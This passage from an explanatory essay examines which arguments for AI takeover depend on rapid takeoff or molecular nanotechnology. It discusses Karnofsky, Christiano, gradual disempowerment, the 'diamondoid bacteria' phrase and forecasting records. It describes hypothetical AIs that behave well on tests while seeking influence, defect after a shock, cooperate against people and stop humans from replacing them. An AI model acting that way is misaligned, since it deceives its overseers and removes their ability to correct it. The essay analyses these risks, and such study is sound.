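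Outsiders can take a few measurements without a company's permission. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms for signs that AI had increased their rate. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published its evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title includes a warning that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, which makes the companies' internal records more important.

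McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish within weeks an analysis of its own speed, including where the company stands against its safety policy. The analysis would be most useful if it gave the growth rate for each quarter since October 2025, alongside training compute and staff numbers. A single average for the year can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end.

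## Whether the case for AI risk depends on either claim

Both claims would look weak if the speed-up at Anthropic turned out to be a one-time gain and attempts to build machines atom by atom never got much further than they have. Many people would still think that AI could take control of the future from humans, because some of the best-known arguments for that conclusion rely on neither claim.

### Which conclusions need which claim

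A rapid takeoff doesn't require nanotechnology, since a software intelligence explosion would run on chips that already exist. Sudden defeat by molecular machines requires both the machines and either a rapid takeoff or something else that gives one AI a long lead in secret. If AI improved gradually, many companies and governments would have systems almost as good as the best one. Some of them would probably have studied the same technology and looked for ways to detect it.

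| Conclusion | Rapid takeoff needed? | Molecular machines needed? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI goes from human level to far beyond it within a year | This is the claim itself | No | AI research that AI can do and keep speeding up |
| An AI kills everyone at once with molecular machines | Yes, or another source of a long secret lead | Yes | An AI with a reason to do it |
| Human-level AIs outnumber and overpower people | No | No | AIs that cooperate against people |
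| Automated institutions stop obeying people | No | No | Training that produces AIs that seek influence |
| People gradually lose their influence | No | No | AI that outcompetes people at most work |

Someone who rejects both claims still has to answer the arguments for the last three conclusions. But those arguments have their own premises, and the failure of the nanotechnology claim is not evidence for those premises.

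### Losing control without either

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could defeat humanity through their numbers. He briefly repeats the usual case about superintelligence and advanced weapons, citing another writer's passage on nanotechnology in a footnote. He then sets that case aside and assumes that AIs are no more capable than people.

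Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky supposes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and running takes 10¹⁴ per second. With as much computation again, the chips that trained the AI could run it for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year. The copies would number about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more chips. If running the AI took a hundred times more computation, there would be only 3 million copies at first. Chan and colleagues' later estimate for OpenAI alone, 2 million to 200 million automated researchers, covers most of the same range.

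Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs would cooperate against people, and asks only whether they would win. He answers the objection that people could switch off the servers by saying that the AIs could find human allies and property that is safe from shutdown, and that by then people would probably have put AI in charge of many robots and weapons. This is the least certain part of the argument, because power stations and chip factories depend on human workers, so AIs that attacked too early would destroy their own supply of electricity and chips.

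Karnofsky's argument partly overlaps with the takeoff debate. He expects that AIs researching efficiency could make their own numbers grow explosively, though the first few hundred million copies don't depend on this. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview with him, has separate parts on explosively fast progress and on an "AI population explosion".

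Christiano describes two other ways to lose control in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A police force that used AI to lower reported crime, for example, might suppress complaints and hide its own failures. Investors might own very profitable companies but have advisers who manipulate them. People would get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

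In the second, training produces some AIs that seek influence for its own sake. These AIs would pass their tests, because behaving well is a good way to gain influence. They would remain useful until a war, a cyberattack or another shock let them stop cooperating when people could no longer recover. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such AIs. He thinks a fast takeoff would make both problems worse, but he would be frightened even with several years to deal with them.

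In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues don't assume that any AI seeks power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they need people. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the US economy, and workers receive about 60 percent of its income. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that insisted on human decision-makers would lose business to companies that didn't.

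This could happen without any visible break in the economic figures. Suppose people direct 100 units of world output, growing by 3 percent a year, while AI systems direct 10 units, growing by 15 percent. After 30 years, people direct about 2.4 times as much output as before, but their share of the total has fallen from 91 to 27 percent. World output never grows faster than 15 percent a year, a rate at which it doubles in about five years. By Christiano's definition, neither a fast nor a slow takeoff has happened.

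Gradual accounts still depend on a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two of them, finds that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stalled at the level of a good assistant, people would keep most of their bargaining power. They would also keep their votes and property for much of the transition. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic power buys political and cultural influence, so losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in the others. That is plausible, but they don't estimate how quickly this would happen, and the effect could be too weak to matter for a very long time.

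### Whether nanotechnology is only an illustration

One reply to Titotal's review of diamond mechanosynthesis was that it was beside the point, because a superintelligence would not be limited to the one plan Yudkowsky described. The reply's logic is correct, and Titotal had not claimed to refute AI risk as a whole. When judging the next decade or so, Titotal had also assumed that no intelligence explosion would happen.

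But losing an example should still change how likely the general claim seems. Let *p* be someone's confidence that a superintelligence would have some quick route to decisive power. Let *q* be the chance that, if such routes exist, the diamondoid plan is one of them. On learning that the plan can't work, that person's confidence should fall to:

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

| Confidence before | Confidence after, if q = 30% | Confidence after, if q = 80% |
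|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.6% | 95% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% |
| 10% | 7% | 2% |

People who were nearly certain can honestly say that the example made little difference to them. Someone who started at 50 percent should change their estimate noticeably, by an amount that depends on *q*. Yudkowsky used this example for more than a decade, partly because Drexler had analysed the finished machines in such detail. That suggests *q* should be fairly high. His own explanation suggests a lower *q*, because if a superintelligence can think of far better plans than he can, his best attempt is weak evidence about the others.

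An outsider can check a worked example, as titotal and bhauth did, by asking whether the bonds would form and where the energy would come from. Without one, a reader who isn't already persuaded has to accept directly that enough intelligence would find a way, and the support for that comes mostly from analogies with chess or human evolution. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that people worried about AI have never agreed on one argument or central text that critics could answer. They wrote this for the website of their company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. Still, if someone replaces every failed example with "something cleverer", no discovery in chemistry can count against the claim. This doesn't make the claim false, but it leaves a doubtful reader with very little evidence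 to judge it by.

Examples based on existing technology are easier to defend, since nobody doubts that dangerous diseases exist. But the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's scenario both kill everyone and make the AI independent, and a disease would only do the killing. Machines that copy themselves from air and sunlight could also build the AI's power supply and its next computers. Without them, the AI would still depend on the people who keep its data centres running, so it would first need enough robots to replace them, or would have to leave many of them alive and working. Taking diamondoid machines out of the scenario therefore slows it down more than it makes it less deadly.

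### What slower routes would change

An AI that had to use laboratories, rented servers and robot factories would leave records of its orders, payments and electricity use. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of noticing and stopping even an attempt to build Drexler-style machinery, if they looked for it. Inspecting factories and tracking large purchases of chips are therefore much more useful against a slow attempt than against one that takes a weekend.

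The same measures would do almost nothing about gradual disempowerment, in which there is no attacker to catch. Kulveit and colleagues want ways to measure how much influence people are losing and to protect what remains. Someone who campaigns against "AI risk" in general may support a policy that addresses only one of these dangers.

More time also doesn't guarantee a response. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares the situation to a revolution, where people can quickly start fighting once they think they can win. Christiano argues that if companies are good at fixing small failures, the world may never see a medium-sized one, the kind most likely to frighten governments into acting.

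The best time to act may also be when the danger looks least convincing. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees. Nobody could easily reverse that decision, because the AIs would be doing nearly everything and could stop anyone who tried to replace them. People would have to set limits earlier, while the AIs were still few and mostly helpful.

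The economics blogger Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that the debate over an intelligence explosion may not matter much. He thinks that if an explosion is possible, only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe a halt is achievable. Halving the pace of progress would only delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He also thinks steady progress is already extraordinary, and points out that nobody calls AI's recent leap in mathematics an explosion. He made a similar point in September, when his introduction to Naam's essay predicted that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

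Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would mean smooth changes in the economy. Industries usually adopt a new technology once it is good enough to be worth buying. Their productivity then rises quickly and soon levels off, as happened with electrification. Steadily improving AI could therefore suddenly upend one industry after another, without any explosion in AI itself.

Smith is right that steady progress could bring most of the same dangers, but a rapid takeoff would still affect who ends up with power. Forethought estimates that AI software has recently become about ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, a company six months ahead of its rivals has software about three times as efficient as theirs. If ten years of progress happened in one year, the same six-month lead would make its software 100,000 times as efficient. Rivals and governments could respond to a threefold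 lead, but probably not to one that large. Smith's dates also depend on the assumption that a slowdown would end when the takeoff began. If companies kept to half speed, a one-year takeoff would last two years, and those might be the most useful years for safety research.

According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until safety work has caught up. His 2019 account doesn't depend on this forecast, but he now thinks the quicker version is possible. Thezvi puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and advises against plans that need more time than that and against plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

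### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Titotal searched for the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" and found nothing earlier than a tweet by Yudkowsky on 15 September 2021. Google Scholar had no results, and nearly all the results elsewhere quoted Yudkowsky or someone repeating him. *AGI Ruin* brought the phrase to many more readers the following year. Titotal guessed that the phrase was poetic licence, meant to make the machines feel more real.

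Some readers saw diamondoid bacteria as a reason to dismiss AI risk. One was the philosopher Émile Torres, who called the idea "patently ridiculous". Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* explains that Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the term "TESCREAL" for a group of futurist beliefs popular in Silicon Valley.

Joe Carlsmith, who takes AI risk very seriously, described in May 2023, while working for Open Philanthropy, how unreal the subject had felt to him for years. He could picture a nuclear war or a plague, but for an AI catastrophe he got only "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining. When he once asked a colleague how an AI would kill them, the colleague answered "whirling knives". Carlsmith listed diamondoid bacteria among the images that left him intellectually convinced of the risk but unable to feel it.

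He used to treat this as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. He gives it less weight now, partly because he felt surprised by chatbots even though he had expected them. A catastrophe can also feel abstract because it hasn't happened yet. He quotes the researcher Katja Grace's comparison with the Second World War, which would have seemed abstract to someone in 1935.

Carlsmith adds a test of whether such estimates are consistent. If you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent today, you should think there is at most a 10 percent chance that you will ever put it at 10 percent. A 10 percent chance of believing 10 percent already accounts for the whole 1 percent, so a higher chance would mean that today's estimate is too low. Someone who laughs at the scenario but expects to take it seriously once AI gets better fails this test.

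None of this makes diamondoid machines more plausible. Some things feel unreal because they are unreal, and Carlsmith still thinks a gut feeling can be a useful warning.

Titotal criticizes the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" as poor communication. It sounds like an established scientific term, so a curious reader will look it up, find that only Yudkowsky uses it, and conclude that he made up the science. The word "bacteria" is also misleading, since the proposed machines would probably not be living cells.

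Defenders reply that Yudkowsky made up only the name. Drexler had described self-copying molecular machines decades earlier, and Freitas had considered ones made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen that could live on air and sunlight. One critic who had credited that detail to Yudkowsky withdrew the claim after being shown Freitas's paper. This earlier work answers the charge that Yudkowsky invented the science, but not titotal's complaint, because a reader who searches for the phrase won't find Freitas's paper. Other defenders take the phrase loosely, as shorthand for organisms engineered to use materials that were never available to evolution. That reading is easier to believe, but Drexler's calculations give it little support because they were about stiff, dry machinery.

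It is hard to say how much damage the phrase has done, because the evidence is a few reactions like these. Torres had other objections to the movement and might have dismissed it anyway. Titotal thought Yudkowsky had stopped using the phrase by 2023, though others had not.

### Track records

Forecasts of molecular nanotechnology have consistently been too early. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive in 2010, and Drexler had reportedly given 2015 as a rough date. Freitas and Merkle extrapolated a date between 2015 and 2019, which was also too early, and the Nanofactory Collaboration is far behind its timetable.

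Forecasts of AI have tended to predict too little progress. Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, concedes that forecasters have "repeatedly underestimated AI progress" and that he could be making the same mistake. Christiano and, to a lesser extent, Yudkowsky underestimated AI's chances at the Mathematical Olympiad, and the acceleration at Anthropic surprised METR's staff.

Nanotechnology and AI often have the same promoters, so the failed nanotechnology forecasts can't be dismissed as the work of a different, less reliable group. Whether those failures count against the promoters' AI forecasts depends on why they happened. One possible reason is that Yudkowsky moves too easily from "physics allows this" to "this will happen soon", a habit that would also affect his expectations about takeoff. But the nanotechnology forecasts also failed because hardly anyone funded the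 work, and that reason doesn't apply to AI, where companies spend billions.

Both explanations are probably partly true, so the missed dates deserve some weight, mostly against the claim about nanotechnology. They are good evidence that people who admire Drexler's designs underestimate how long the engineering takes, but weaker evidence about whether software can improve itself, a question that involves different obstacles and on which there is far more data. For the same reason, Yudkowsky's slightly better forecast about the Olympiad is no reason to trust him on carbon chemistry, and knowing about crystals doesn't help titotal predict how soon AI research will be automated.

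The 1999 guess also didn't test the claim people now debate about what a superintelligence could do. It was a date for the arrival of nanotechnology, and no superintelligence has existed to try building it.

Thezvi writes that past predictive failures "are not what is important" and that what matters is what happens next. That is mostly right for someone who can evaluate the evidence directly. But most people can't judge a simulation of a germanium tool tip or an estimate of the returns to AI research, so they have to decide whom to trust, and a forecaster's record is one of the few things they can check.

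The takeoff forecasts now carry the same risk. In the discussion of *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a commenter who expects superintelligence to take longer worries that if today's language models don't lead to it, the AI risk movement could lose a lot of credibility, and deserve to, even if the danger were still coming in five or fifteen years. The commenter wants someone prominent to say publicly that superintelligence could kill everyone but probably isn't coming soon, so that someone would still be believed if the early dates passed.
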